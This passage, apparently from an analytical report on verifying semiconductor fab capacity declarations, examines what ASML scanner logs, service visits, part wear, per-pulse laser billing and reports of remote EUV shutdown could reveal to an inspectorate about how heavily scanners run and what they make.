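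There is much less public information about dose, recipes and masks. Gerhardt's slides list the ways ASML fetches files but not what the files contain, so they don't show whether ASML routinely receives dose settings, recipe names or mask identifiers. PDF Solutions advertises the link partly as a way for fabs to control access to process data and production recipes, which suggests many fabs hold recipes back, or would like to. An ASML engineer may still see some of this information during a repair, but that does not by itself give ASML a record of the recipes a fab ran over a year.

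### A week of state logs

The record closest to a capacity declaration is the log of how a machine spent its time. SEMI's standard for this, known as E10, sorts every hour into one of six states that cannot overlap, as SEMI's *Specification for Definition and Measurement of Equipment Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability* sets out. The aim of E10 and its companion standards, according to PDF Solutions, is to account for every minute of a machine's life in the factory. An invented week for one EUV scanner might look like this:

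| State | What the scanner is doing | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Productive | Processing wafers for production | 118 |
| Standby | Fit to run, but waiting for wafers or an operator | 20 |
| Engineering | Fit to run, but in use for experiments | 8 |
| Scheduled downtime | Planned maintenance | 12 |
| Unscheduled downtime | Broken down or under repair | 10 |
| Non-scheduled | Outside the fab's planned working hours | 0 |
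| Total | | 168 |

The scanner was fit to run for 146 hours, the sum of its productive, standby and engineering time. INFICON, a supplier of fab-management software, calls this sum uptime. Availability was 146 ÷ 168, or 87 per cent, and utilisation was 118 ÷ 168, or 70 per cent.

A chipmaker could honestly report a different utilisation. INFICON's *A New Metric for the Functional Utilization that Drives Cycle Time* notes that fabs divide productive time by different totals. Dividing by uptime gives 81 per cent, while dividing by only the sum of productive and standby time gives 86 per cent. A declaration form would have to specify the divisor or require the hours instead.

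Availability also depends on how the fab labels its hours. Suppose its engineers spent six of the eight engineering hours getting the scanner ready to print again. Some fabs might log those six hours as engineering time because engineers did the work. INFICON's *What Do We Mean When We Refer to Tool Availability?* recommends counting time as downtime if production could not have used the machine. The six hours would then be downtime, and availability would be 140 ÷ 168, or 83 per cent.

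ASML has the same difficulty with real logs. Its software automatically converts machine data into E10-style states, but staff then correct the results by hand. ASML's *Data Science Internship*, an advertisement for a student to improve the process, explains why. The order of tasks can be ambiguous, the software has difficulty interpreting tests, and the reason for an activity is sometimes written in a logbook but not in the event log. ASML uses the corrected states in its contracts with customers, so they are presumably checked with some care.

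ASML and its customers are likely to take care in recording whether a machine is working or broken, because buyers complain about availability. ASML would want to object if a customer recorded too much downtime, and the customer would object if ASML recorded too little. They have less reason to argue over whether a working machine was printing chips for sale or running tests, unless a service charge depends on it.

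A chipmaker could exploit this to hide production. In the example, it might relabel 12 productive hours as engineering time. Availability would stay at 87 per cent, so anyone watching for breakdowns would see nothing wrong, but utilisation would fall to 106 ÷ 168, or 63 per cent. At 120 wafers an hour, the fab would have hidden 1,440 exposure passes in a week. The false label would also be in a part of the logs that is hard for ASML's software to interpret.

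An inspectorate could remove most of the temptation to report production as engineering time by adding productive and engineering hours together. The total is 126 hours, or 75 per cent of the week, however the fab divides it. This would overstate the output of a fab that does a lot of genuine testing, but such a fab could ask for a deduction if it showed inspectors the test wafers or a record of scrapping them.

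### Location, load and product

This table shows how much each kind of record can reveal about where a scanner is, how heavily it runs and what it makes. The judgements assume that the record is complete and has not been falsified.

| Record | Location | Load | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer counts | None alone | Strong: counts exposure passes directly | None |
| Time in each state | None alone | Strong, but weak at separating production from tests | None |
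| Source pulses | None alone | Good check on wafer counts | Very little |
| Exposure dose | None alone | Helps to explain a machine's speed | A hint about the layer |
| Alignment and focus results | None alone | Shows that wafers went through | Possibly a fingerprint of the process |
| Errors and downtime | None alone | Moderate: shows when the machine could not run | Very little |
| Recipe and mask identifiers | None alone | Shows how passes divide among layers | Strong, if inspectors can link the names to designs |

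The first column is so uniform because scanners can work without measuring their location. ASML's files record which site each machine is at, and the remote connection gives some further evidence of this because the data arrive through an appliance in a particular fab. But a fab could run a cable from that appliance to a machine in the building next door, or conceivably much further away. A live connection is best treated as evidence that a known machine is still working, which helps to confirm a delivery record but cannot replace one.

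Machine data are most useful for measuring load. A wafer count shows that a delivered machine has been running and how much it has run, in the unit an inspectorate wants. An annual total of passes would also be hard to explain away as brief testing.

A log can provide some evidence about the product being made, because a recipe has to specify the size and arrangement of the fields on the wafer. If a chipmaker declared that it was making a large AI processor that nearly filled the scanner's maximum field, a log showing fields too small for that chip would contradict the declaration. Full-sized fields would be much weaker evidence that the declaration was true, because a fab making phone chips can print many of them in one large field.

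The height measurements may also contain information about the product. Berghuis explains that the scanner has to correct them for errors caused by the layers and patterns already on the wafer. In principle, an analyst could learn to recognise a product from these corrections without seeing the mask. Inspectors would need reference wafers from a known design, and chipmakers would probably object that the same analysis could expose their processes to ASML or a rival. The method is worth testing, but it would be a poor basis for a treaty before then.

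Mask identifiers would be far simpler to use, but they are only names chosen by the fab. If a fab labeled the mask for an AI processor "phone chip 7", the log would accurately record a misleading name. Inspectors would have to examine the mask itself, or finished chips, to find out what the fab was making.

### Whether to believe the logs

Machine data contain many mistakes, even when recorded honestly. Berghuis wanted to study rejected wafers as well as downtime but had to leave them out because the records were inconsistent. Zero G Talent's *Business engineering industrial engineering internship*, a repost of an ASML advertisement, describes repair-time data with timestamp gaps and "inconsistent logging practices". Even the replacement of a major part can be hard to find in the data. *Improving Wafer Table Swap Classification in Lithography Systems*, a thesis using ASML data, describes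 an attempt to detect when a wafer table, the part that holds the wafer during exposure, had been swapped. Only 64 swaps were confirmed, and others had to be inferred from signs such as changes in productivity.

Inspectors would therefore see many discrepancies at fabs that had done nothing wrong. Files can also go missing for good reasons. PDF Solutions offers fabs a tool that copies files off a machine and then erases them, so that a full disk does not crash the machine. An inspectorate would soon lose the chipmakers' cooperation if it treated every gap as a violation, but excusing them all would let a cheating fab hide violations.

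A fab that set out to cheat would have the advantage of physical control, because it owns the building, runs the network, and decides which files the appliance lets out. Gerhardt names data integrity and authenticity among ASML's requirements for the link, but these protect a file only on its way from the fab to ASML, not from tampering beforehand. SEMI's security standards have a similar limit. SEMI's *From static compliance to operational proof* describes rules for securing fab equipment and reporting the security status of its computers. Those rules address threats to the factory, while an inspectorate would be worried about cheating by the factory's owner.

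The easiest way to falsify a log is to leave something out. A fab could disconnect a scanner, run it for a weekend and blame the network for the missing data, but anyone who checked the running totals would see that the wafer and pulse counts had risen. To lower the counts, the fab would have to alter software that ASML wrote and updates, on a machine that ASML's engineers regularly open.

Faking a whole weekend of idleness would be harder still, because the event log, sensor readings, counters and wear on parts would all have to agree across millions of entries. ASML already reconstructs events from such details. Fluxicon describes how an ASML team used machine logs to identify recoveries, the tests and calibrations that follow a repair, and compared them with the ideal sequence of 140 steps. A cheat might do better to copy a real idle weekend and change the dates. An analyst could catch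 that by looking for readings that repeat too exactly, since real sensors drift.

None of this makes the logs tamper-proof. A chipmaker with government backing could probably hire people able to forge them, so the inspectorate would want other records that the same people could not alter. The fab's production software also keeps a history of the machine's use. Critical Manufacturing's *E116 Process State Model* shows how such software records productive time when the machine signals that it is busy and standby when it signals that it is idle. Comparing this history with the scanner's log would expose a clumsy alteration, but the fab controls both records, so a match is only weak evidence that the log is genuine.

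The neighbouring machines are more promising. Since every pass needs fresh resist, the coating machine's count should roughly match the scanner's, allowing for tests and for wafers that the fab strips and prints again. If the coating machine's maker also collects logs, a fab misreporting its count would have to send consistent false data to two suppliers. Other companies' equipment supports the scanner from below the cleanroom floor, and Silicon Semiconductor describes such equipment as having its own availability data. These records would be more useful for detecting that a scanner ran while it was supposedly broken than for counting wafers exactly.

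PDF Solutions might hold another useful record, even if it sees no production data. Its software reports on file transfers. If those reports are stored outside the fab, they could show, for example, that a scanner's nightly download stopped for three days in March. The fab could not then hide the interruption, though the inspectorate would still have to find out why it happened.

The strongest independent record would come from equipment that the inspectorate installed itself. Baker lists such instruments alongside inspections for tampering, and an instrument left for months in a suspect's building does need checking as much as the scanner. A sealed counter at the point where wafers enter the scanner would be enough to test the wafer totals. It would not need access to recipes or masks, which might make it easier for a chipmaker to accept. It could not distinguish a test wafer from one for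 sale, so inspectors would still have to follow some of the wafers labelled as tests to see whether they were scrapped or made into chips.

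## Service visits, spare parts and bills

An inspectorate would need a chipmaker's consent to install a sealed counter, but some evidence of a scanner's work already exists outside the fab. ASML sends people and parts to keep the machine running, and charges for them. This evidence is cruder than a log, but a chipmaker can't change it by editing files on its own network.

### The people at the machine

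According to ASML's *Customer Support*, about 10,000 support engineers look after more than 5,000 lithography machines. That is an average of about two engineers per machine, across models ranging from the newest EUV scanners to the PAS 5500, a model from the early 1990s that ASML (2025) intends to keep working until at least 2035.

ASML's *US Customer Support at a glance* explains that the company assigns each frontline engineer to one customer's fab. These engineers are generalists, and the customer calls them first. If they can't solve a problem, they turn to specialists in one part of the machine, who usually advise remotely. Other engineers travel between fabs to handle installations, moves and serious breakdowns. More than 1,000 support staff at headquarters in Veldhoven develop procedures, tools and training for the rest.

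ASML also teaches customers' engineers to troubleshoot and maintain its machines. Repairs by these engineers may leave no service report at ASML, so an inspectorate would need to know how much of the work they do. ASML's records are probably most complete for EUV scanners, which depend on the company most, and least complete for old DUV machines whose owners know them well.

### From alarm to closed work order

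Suppose the laser on an immersion DUV scanner begins to lose power at two in the morning. The main steps of this hypothetical repair follow ASML's descriptions of the work.

The scanner logs a fault and stops. ASML's engineer on the night shift opens a work order with the machine's serial number, the time and the symptoms. Simple checks don't help, so the engineer calls a laser specialist, who studies the machine's data and concludes that the discharge chamber, where the laser makes its light, has worn out. The engineer requests a new one. ASML keeps spare parts near its customers' machines and says it meets more than 99 per cent of requests within 24 hours.

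The laser came from Cymer, a company in San Diego that ASML bought in 2013. ASML advertises separately for engineers to look after Cymer's lasers. The advertisement asks them to diagnose faults by telephone or on site, make sure parts are available, and complete service and expense reports. They must also pass a customer's background checks and safety training before entering its cleanroom.

The laser engineer signs in at the fab, swaps the chambers, and records both serial numbers and the old chamber's pulse count. The scanner then runs calibrations and prints test wafers. Once the customer accepts the machine back, the engineer finishes the report and closes the work order, and the old chamber goes for refurbishment.

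| Record | Who is likely to hold it | What an inspector could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the event log | The fab, and often ASML | When the scanner stopped |
| Work order and service report | ASML | That a scanner with this serial number was at this site, and its condition |
| Parts request and delivery papers | ASML and its carriers | Which part went to which address |
| Site entry log | The fab | When the engineer arrived and left |
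| Expense report | ASML | That the engineer travelled to the site |
| Old chamber and its pulse count | ASML | How much the laser had fired |
| Results of the final tests | The fab and ASML | That the scanner was fit to run again |
| Charge, or entry under a service contract | ASML and the chipmaker | That both sides accepted that the work took place |

A service report is better evidence of location than a live data connection, because an engineer worked on the machine in person. To fake one, a chipmaker would need the engineer's help, and the parts deliveries and travel expenses would have to match. A long gap in the reports would also be worth investigating. If a scanner had gone six months without a visit, it might be idle, the chipmaker might be maintaining it alone, or it might have been moved.

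ASML sells a relocation service that covers planning, engineers and tool rental, so an ordinary move should generate a separate order. Customers can presumably move some DUV machines without using the service.

### What an engineer can see

A frontline engineer walks past the same scanners every day. After a year, that engineer would know how many the fab has and which are usually busy, and would probably notice if a scanner the fab had recorded as idle was running all night. No visiting inspector could know the fab as well. This knowledge would be most useful for detecting the second of Baker's ways to cheat, running undeclared machines inside a declared fab. ASML's engineers would almost certainly have worked on an undeclared EUV scanner, but they might not know about an old DUV scanner kept behind a locked door and maintained by the chipmaker's own staff.

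Engineers see much less of what the fab is making. An engineer could estimate the size of the fields on a patterned wafer by eye, but the circuits inside them are far too small to see. The mask usually travels in a closed pod. The scanner's screen may show the name of a recipe or a lot, but the fab chose those names. Engineers also do much of their work when production has stopped and the machine holds test wafers.

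ASML's applications specialists may know more. They help customers get better results from working scanners, and ASML says they gather information about a customer's production requirements to do so. A specialist correcting the focus on a difficult layer may have to learn a good deal about that layer, but still might not know whether the finished chip was an AI processor or some other large chip made by the same process. Chipmakers would probably object most strongly to inspectors questioning these specialists.

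A service report describes a fault and how the engineer fixed it. The engineer isn't an inspector and has no reason to mention a new scanner in the next bay, so inspectors would have to ask about it.

### Wear as a meter

Some parts of a scanner wear out through use, so how often engineers replace them roughly indicates how heavily the scanner has been used. In a DUV laser, an electrical discharge through a mixture of gases makes each pulse of light and slightly wears the chamber. Cymer's *Form 10-K* for 2012, an annual filing with the American stock market regulator, lists discharge chambers and certain optical components among the parts that need replacing or refurbishing after long operation.

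The most advanced Cymer laser in that filing fires 6,000 pulses a second. For production, it needs to fire only while the scanner is sweeping across a field. If each sweep takes a twentieth of a second, a field receives 300 pulses, and a wafer with 100 fields receives 30,000. Suppose that a chamber lasts for 30 billion pulses, which is an assumption but a plausible one:

30,000,000,000 pulses ÷ 30,000 pulses per pass = 1,000,000 exposure passes

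A scanner that exposed a million wafers a year would therefore need a new chamber about once a year. If engineers replaced eight chambers in a year at a fab with ten such scanners, the scanners probably made about eight million passes between them. (The most advanced lasers have two chambers, so the calculation should count only one of each pair.)

The estimate is much worse for a single machine. The imaginary fab with one scanner declared 1,000 wafer starts a month but could start 1,296. If its scanner was an immersion DUV machine, the declared output would need 50,000 passes, or 1.5 billion pulses, a month. At that rate a chamber would last 20 months, compared with about 15 at the higher output. But chamber lifetimes vary, so one early replacement wouldn't prove cheating. Early replacements on dozens of scanners over several years would be much harder to explain as normal variation.

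The pulse count that the engineer notes when removing the chamber is more useful than knowing only that it was replaced, because the inspector doesn't have to assume a lifetime for the chamber. If the old chamber had fired 29 billion pulses in 15 months, the scanner averaged about 1.9 billion a month, well above the 1.5 billion that the declaration implies.

EUV scanners have a comparable part, the collector, which is a large curved mirror that gathers light from the exploding tin. Tin slowly dirties it, so it reflects less light, and eventually engineers replace it. ASML describes a source that hits tin droplets up to 50,000 times a second. If the source fires at that rate for 12 seconds to expose one wafer, each wafer takes 600,000 pulses. If a collector lasted for 150 billion pulses, again an assumed figure, it would last for 250,000 wafer passes, and three replacements in a year would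 suggest about 750,000 passes.

That figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two. A layer that needs twice the dose takes roughly twice as many pulses, so the same three collectors might represent only 375,000 passes. The collector also has no fixed lifetime. As it dims, the scanner slows down, and a fab with urgent orders may run the slower scanner for a few more weeks rather than stop it now to replace the collector.

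Tin consumption is a poor measure of how heavily a machine is used. The source produces a steady stream of droplets even when the laser is not firing at them, so the amount of tin consumed depends mostly on how long the source is switched on. The quantities are also small. If each droplet is 27 thousandths of a millimetre across, 50,000 a second amount to about 300 grams of tin a day.

The wafer table should give a more direct count of wafers, because it wears as they land on it. But table replacements are hard to find in ASML's data, so an inspectorate would need better records of them.

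Improvements to parts would also make it harder to estimate output from purchases. Cymer told investors that it continually tried to extend the lives of its replacement modules. It also offered a control system designed to double the life of the gas in its immersion lasers. After a fab installed the system, its gas purchases would have fallen by half, and anyone using them to estimate output might have concluded that production had fallen too. Inspectors would need the maker to tell them the expected lifetime of each version of a part.

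A chipmaker could also distort the count by stockpiling parts or buying refurbished ones elsewhere. Inspectors should therefore count the worn parts that come out of machines, not the new ones a fab orders. Many worn parts go back to the maker. Cymer charged less for a new module if the customer returned the old one, because it could reuse some of the metal components. ASML reports a 90 per cent reuse rate for parts returned from the field and its own factories, but that figure doesn't show how many worn parts customers send back.

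A returned chamber also provides physical evidence of use. A chipmaker might alter the pulse count on the laser's computer, but an expert who opened the chamber could still see whether it was nearly new or nearly worn out.

### Paying by the pulse

Some chipmakers have paid for their lasers' upkeep by the pulse, which gives an inspectorate better evidence of use than wear does. Before 2007, the laser maker Cymer mainly sold its customers spare parts and labour as they needed them. Its president, Ed Brown, complained in *OnPulse Support Service* (2007) that this arrangement could lead to "conflicting operational goals". He presumably meant that a company selling spare parts earns more when they wear out quickly, while its customers want them to last.

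OnPulse, the contract Cymer introduced that year, removed much of the conflict. The chipmaker paid for each pulse its lasers fired, and Cymer provided parts, maintenance and remote monitoring. Cymer now made more money if each chamber lasted longer.

Laser Focus World's *Cymer's OnPulse LaserLife program covers 900 installed lithography light sources* gives an early count for the OnPulse contract, and by the end of 2012 it covered more than 77 per cent of Cymer's lasers in active production. Cymer's revenue from contracts and service agreements, which include OnPulse, rose from $225 million in 2010 to $325 million in 2012. Over the same period, its revenue from selling and refurbishing parts outside those contracts fell from $114 million to $47 million.

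According to the filing, Cymer recognised OnPulse revenue each month based on the number of pulses customers had used. Cymer must therefore have had monthly pulse counts for most of the world's working DUV lasers, since it made a substantial majority of them.

After ASML took over Cymer, EEJournal (2015) still said that OnPulse costs "scale directly with wafer production". ASML may have changed the terms since then, so an inspectorate would have to check that the monthly count still exists.

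If it does, it may cover scanners that ASML didn't make. In 2012 Cymer supplied lasers to Nikon and Canon as well as to ASML, and sold OnPulse contracts directly to chipmakers. ASML's subsidiary Cymer might therefore know how many pulses some rival scanners fire, even though ASML's sales list doesn't include them. There would also be gaps, because some ASML scanners may have lasers that Cymer doesn't service. Gigaphoton, a Japanese company that was Cymer's only competitor in DUV lasers, sold to the same scanner makers.

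It is less clear whether ASML charges EUV customers by the wafer. ASML's *Financial performance*, part of its annual report for 2025, attributes some of that year's growth in service and upgrade sales to "higher levels of lithography tool use for certain customers". Some of ASML's income therefore rises when customers use their scanners more. This could be because ASML charges per wafer or because busy customers buy more spare parts, and the statement covers DUV machines as well. ASML does have the wafer counts it would need to charge that way.

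### A count with two interested parties

Under a contract like OnPulse, the chipmaker pays Cymer more when the pulse count is higher, and both companies can check the count. Cymer monitors the lasers remotely, and it has sold chipmakers a tool called SmartPulse that shows them their light sources' data in real time. If the two companies' figures differ, whichever is losing money will want to know why. Because Cymer's reported revenue depended on the count, its auditors also had a reason to test how the company produced it, though probably not to check every fab.

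An inspectorate could benefit from this checking without paying for it. If the fab with one scanner made its extra 296 wafers a month, its laser would fire another 444 million pulses. The chipmaker would have to either pay Cymer for those pulses and deny the extra production to inspectors, or deceive Cymer as well. The monthly bill would be about 30 per cent too high for the declared output from the first month, whereas the chamber might take more than a year to wear out. Labelling the extra production as engineering time wouldn't help, because a test wafer takes as many pulses as one made for sale.

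But the chipmaker and Cymer disagree only about money. The chipmaker could offer a fixed monthly fee in place of the true count, and Cymer would lose nothing by accepting. I don't expect this evasion to be common, because ASML would be risking its reputation and perhaps its export licences for very little gain. But a government that owned both the chipmaker and a laser company could arrange it easily.

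A simpler trick would be to leave a few lasers out of the contract and buy parts for them separately. Inspectors could look for this by comparing the lasers under contract with the scanners on line 2 of the declaration. They would have to ask who maintained any lasers missing from the contract.

Inspectors would also need to see the pulse counts as well as the amounts billed. Cymer promised OnPulse customers a lower cost per pulse each year, so use could rise while the bill stayed the same. Even if the count was accurate, a chipmaker with too many pulses might claim that its layers had needed unusually high doses, and inspectors would have to check that claim against the dose settings in the scanner's log.

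### Installed-base revenue

ASML's Installed Base Management sales may look like a measure of how heavily its machines are used. ASML defines them as sales of service and "field options", which include upgrades to machines already in customers' fabs. These sales came to €8.2 billion in 2025, up 26 per cent from €6.5 billion the year before.

They have grown even faster in 2026. ASML (2026) reported €2.49 billion for the first quarter and €2.76 billion for the second. In *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, gives €3.3 billion for the third quarter and forecasts €3.7 billion for the fourth. That would bring the total for the year to about €12.2 billion, an increase of roughly 50 per cent.

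Upgrades can raise sales without any increase in scanner use, because ASML can sell an upgrade for a scanner that then stands idle. Third-quarter sales were €400 million above ASML's forecast, and Dassen said that upgrades were the main reason. The sales figures therefore don't show that the scanners were used 50% more. The timing of upgrades can also move revenue between categories. In 2025 ASML improved many EUV scanners after delivery, which Dassen said shifted a substantial part of its revenue from EUV systems to the installed base.

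The total also covers thousands of very different machines. Dividing the €8.2 billion for 2025 by 5,000 machines gives about €1.6 million each, which is probably a poor estimate for either an EUV scanner or a PAS 5500. ASML doesn't break the figure down by fab. Even if it did, a busy fab that did its own maintenance might pay less than a quiet one that had just upgraded its scanners.

An upgrade order for one named scanner would be far more useful, because an upgrade changes line 3, the fab's installed capacity. In 2025 ASML finished upgrading NXE:3800E EUV scanners in customers' fabs to their full specification of 220 wafers an hour, 37 per cent more than the previous model. Dassen told investors that customers like upgrades because they quickly add capacity "within your existing footprint". That also makes the added capacity harder for an inspectorate to detect, since there is no new building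 for a satellite to photograph and no new serial number to add to line 2. A chipmaker could list every scanner correctly and still understate its capacity by using the old speeds, but an inspectorate could learn from ASML's upgrade orders which scanners had become faster and when.

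## Reports that ASML can disable machines remotely

ASML can speed up a scanner inside a customer's fab, and it may also be able to stop one. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML could disable EUV machines remotely. Retellings soon described a secret "kill switch", which was more than Bloomberg's sources had claimed. Their claim matters to an inspectorate because ASML would need some way of reaching a machine to stop it, and might learn something about the machine by the same route.

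### What Bloomberg's sources said

The story concerned Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's advanced chips and has bought more EUV machines than anyone else. Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024) opens by stating that ASML and TSMC "have ways to disable" the machines if China invades.

All the sources were anonymous. In the long version of the story that the Taipei Times (2024) carried, two people said American officials had privately raised the danger of an invasion with Dutch and Taiwanese officials. Two others said the Dutch government had met ASML about the threat, that ASML had reassured officials it could disable the machines remotely, and that the Netherlands had run simulations of an invasion. The story gives little detail on the method. EUV machines need regular servicing and updates, and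 the sources said this work gives ASML a way to shut them down remotely, in effect a "kill switch". They also said the machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts.

The central claim comes from an anonymous account of what ASML told the Dutch government. Nobody in the story describes a test or explains what a machine would do when it received the signal. The story has even less detail about TSMC's own means of disabling the machines, but TSMC has little need for a special one because it runs the fabs. Some of ASML's service contracts also let customers such as TSMC do routine maintenance and access their machines' systems.

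ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, and the White House and two American departments did not reply. The Register's *ASML could brick Taiwan's chipmaking machines in case of uninvited guests* (2024) reports that ASML also refused to discuss a kill switch, though it confirmed that its equipment needs a lot of maintenance. These refusals are weak evidence either way, because ASML had good reason to reassure the Dutch government in private and avoid the subject with its customers, whatever its machines can do.

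The nearest thing to official confirmation came two days later from Wu Cheng-wen, Taiwan's new technology minister. Bloomberg's *Taiwan Minister Says Chip Machines Can Be Remotely Shut Off* (2024) reports that when a lawmaker asked him about the story, he answered that "it can be done". But his reasoning applied to any machinery linked online, and he cited no knowledge of ASML's scanners in particular. In the paper it circulated in Washington in 2026, ASML reportedly claimed that it could detect an interruption in an EUV machine, which does not mean that it could cause one.

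### How the story grew

Later articles added details that Bloomberg's sources had not supplied. DatacenterDynamics wrote that ASML had "installed" a kill switch in a machine at TSMC and had run the simulations. Heise's *In case China invades Taiwan* names the American government, not the Dutch, as the one ASML reassured. NL Times' *ASML can remotely disable chip machines if China invades Taiwan* (2024) adds that TSMC gave the same assurances. Techzine's *ASML chip machines can be remotely disabled* identifies the machines as the newest type of EUV scanner, at about €350 million each, but Bloomberg's price of just over €200 million fits the standard type. OECD's *ASML Can Remotely Disable EUV Lithography to Cripple TSMC* (2024), an AI-written entry in a monitor of AI incidents, calls the shut-off "AI-enabled".

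"Installed" is the most misleading of these additions because it makes an ability sound like a device. All five articles rely on Bloomberg, so they do not corroborate its report. heise usefully notes that the publicity should also be understood as a warning to China. If Bloomberg's sources wanted to deter an invasion, they had a motive to make the shut-off sound quick and certain.

### A command, an update or a lack of support

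Bloomberg's wording would fit three quite different capabilities. The one with the best evidence behind it is also likely to be the slowest.

The most dramatic possibility is a stop command that the scanner already accepts. This looks easy to engineer, since a scanner stops itself when a measurement goes badly wrong, and ASML's remote link can carry authorised commands. A connected machine could stop within seconds or minutes. But no public document shows that a remote stop is among those commands. TNW's *Chip wars* (2024) suggests that one of the millions of lines of code in ASML's software may well contain a kill switch, but this is a guess. The command would also have to pass through equipment that the fab controls. TSMC would presumably let it through during an invasion, but soldiers who reached the fab before the command arrived could unplug the cable. Even a successful stop might not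 last, because operators routinely restart scanners. To put a machine out of use for long, the command would have to lock or damage it.

A software update could lock the machine. The Register understood Bloomberg to mean a shutdown delivered in an update during maintenance. Richard Gordon, a former analyst at the research firm Gartner, told The Register that ASML regularly updates software remotely and could shut the machines down that way. This fits Bloomberg's wording quite well, but such a shutdown would probably take hours or days. The fab would normally have to take the scanner out of production to install the update, and it could postpone an update it did not trust.

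ASML could get around this in peacetime by, for example, making scanners require a new authorisation code every 30 days to keep running. An invader who unplugged the cable could then use the machine only until its current code expired. At 2,900 exposure passes a day, the pace of the busiest EUV machine in ASML's published figures, that could mean up to 87,000 more passes. There is no public evidence of such a code. Andrew Buss of the research firm IDC told The Register he would not be surprised if export licences required something like a kill switch, but he did not claim to know of any licence that did.

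The machines could also stop working if ASML stopped supporting them. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, described this kind of dependence in a CNN interview that Fortune (2022) dates to 1 August 2022. He said an invasion of Taiwan would leave TSMC's factory "not operable" because it relies on a real-time connection with Europe, Japan and the United States, "from materials to chemicals to spare parts to engineering software and diagnosis", as NBC Bay Area quotes him. Bloomberg placed the interview in September and quoted the warning without this list, which made it easier to read the remark as a hint about a remote off switch. Liu was talking about supplies and support, and he hoped the prospect of losing TSMC's chips would make people in China "think twice", the Taipei Times (2022) reported.

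Others agree with him that the machines depend on their makers' support. Buss thought they would probably not last long without it, and Gordon asked why anyone would bother to disable them. Evertiq's *ASML* expresses doubt that the technicians would stay in Taiwan during an invasion. ASML itself stresses that EUV machines need constant support, according to DutchNews (2026).

None of them estimates how many days or weeks the machines would last. A fab's scanners would probably fail one by one. Suppose a fab has 20 EUV scanners, and each has a 5 per cent chance every week, an invented figure, of a fault that only ASML can fix. The fab would lose about one scanner in the first week, and would have about 12 left after ten weeks and five after six months. It could keep more of them running by stocking spares or taking parts from failed scanners. TSMC's engineers could also do some of the maintenance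 if they stayed and cooperated. Gradual failure would therefore be much less reassuring than a remote switch to a government hoping to deny an invader the use of the fab.

### What ASML would need to know

To stop a particular scanner remotely, ASML would need a working connection to it and a way to identify it. If Taiwan were invaded, the company would want to stop only the scanners on the island, so it would need a record of each machine's site. It would also want a reply from each of those scanners confirming that it had stopped.

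ASML would not need to know what a machine was printing to disable it, just as a phone company can block a stolen handset without listening to its calls. The company's statement in Bloomberg's story that it cannot access customers' proprietary data is therefore compatible with being able to stop their machines. An inspectorate that confirmed this ability would have some support for line 2 of a capacity declaration, the list of scanners, but would learn almost nothing about wafer starts or products.

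Withholding parts requires even less knowledge, since ASML can refuse to ship a laser chamber without knowing whether the scanner is running. But ordinary service does give the company information. At an event in November 2026, its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that servicing by the original maker is how a company gets an accurate picture of a machine's condition, according to *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转* (王, 2026). He added that if ASML left its Chinese customers' fabs, the machines would not necessarily stop, but ASML would lose "control" of them. Fouquet was arguing against an American plan to ban such servicing, so he had an interest in emphasising what Washington would lose.

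Soon afterwards he said that ASML knows where every EUV machine is and how it is running, as 驱动之家's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026) reports. An inspectorate could use that knowledge even if ASML could not stop the machines.

### Verifying a production halt

Suppose governments agreed to halt AI chip production for 90 days, and ASML sent a stop command to every EUV scanner in the declared fabs. The command alone would prove little, because a fab might restart its machines. Inspectors could verify the halt better if each scanner stayed connected and kept reporting its wafer count. A scanner that had exposed 4,000,000 wafers when the halt began should report the same total at the end, apart from any tests the inspectors had allowed. Running a scanner secretly for one weekend, at 2,900 passes a day, would add 5,800 to the count. A command that shut down the whole machine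 would make verification harder, because the machine could no longer report anything.

A brief stop might be more useful for checking a machine's identity, since a live connection alone does not prove which machine is sending the data. An inspector beside a scanner could ask ASML to stop it and watch whether it did, but this would interrupt production and might spoil the wafers inside. ASML could instead make the scanner display an agreed code on its screen, which would provide much the same proof.

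Stopping the EUV scanners would not stop the whole fab. Wafers already past their last EUV layer could still be finished. Immersion DUV scanners could still make some advanced chips by multipatterning, and Bloomberg's sources described remote disabling only for EUV machines. If the agreement allowed the fab to keep making phone chips, a stop command would be too blunt, because the same scanner can print both permitted and prohibited chips. If the agreement closed the fab completely, satellite pictures and electricity readings could already provide much of the evidence that it had shut down.

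A kill switch also would not prevent Chinese engineers from studying a captured machine, as Gordon pointed out. Similarly, a government that left the agreement would still have its disabled scanners and could try to unlock them.

### Why customers might cut the link

A stop command could also cut off the inspectorate's data. The same link carries files out of the fab and ASML's commands into it, so a chipmaker that feared the commands might disconnect its machines.

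The Chinese newspaper Global Times raised a similar objection the day after Bloomberg's story. 倪 and 李 (2024), in *美媒:阿斯麦向荷兰政府保证,有能力远程瘫痪台积电位于台湾地区最先进的极紫外光刻机*, quote Luo Guozhao, the founder of a technology company, as saying that disabling a scanner remotely is not technically difficult. He said the industry knows this but does not discuss it openly because doing so would hurt companies' reputations. He expected a real threat from ASML to damage its customers' trust worldwide. The newspaper is state-run and had political reasons to print this, but ASML also seems to worry about losing customers' trust. When a Dutch book claimed that the company had offered to spy for the United States, ASML's *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025) called any reference to an offer to act on a government's behalf "factually incorrect".

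There is little sign that the 2024 reports drove customers away from remote connections. Intel was still rolling out ASML's link more than a year later. But Intel is an American company, and a Chinese chipmaker has more reason to fear a command that Washington might request. Disconnecting would protect it only from remote commands and updates. The chipmaker would still depend on ASML for parts, and its repairs would probably take longer.

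A fab could instead let files out and block commands from coming in. ASML could then no longer repair machines remotely, but it could still receive the wafer counts. An inspectorate should probably accept this arrangement, and even promise chipmakers that it would never ask ASML to stop a machine. The inspectorate would have to give up the test with the code on the screen, but its inspectors could still read serial numbers and wafer counts at the machines.

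## From scanner hours to wafers and chips

A scanner's counter records exposure passes, while a chipmaker declares wafer starts. Converting between the two is simple arithmetic, but it requires the number of passes each wafer needs, which is hard to establish from outside the fab.

### The formula

In the imaginary fab with one scanner, 500 hours at 100 wafers an hour and 50 passes per wafer came to 1,000 wafer starts. The same arithmetic works for any number of similar scanners:

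monthly wafer starts = machines × wafers per hour × hours in the month × utilisation ÷ exposure passes per wafer

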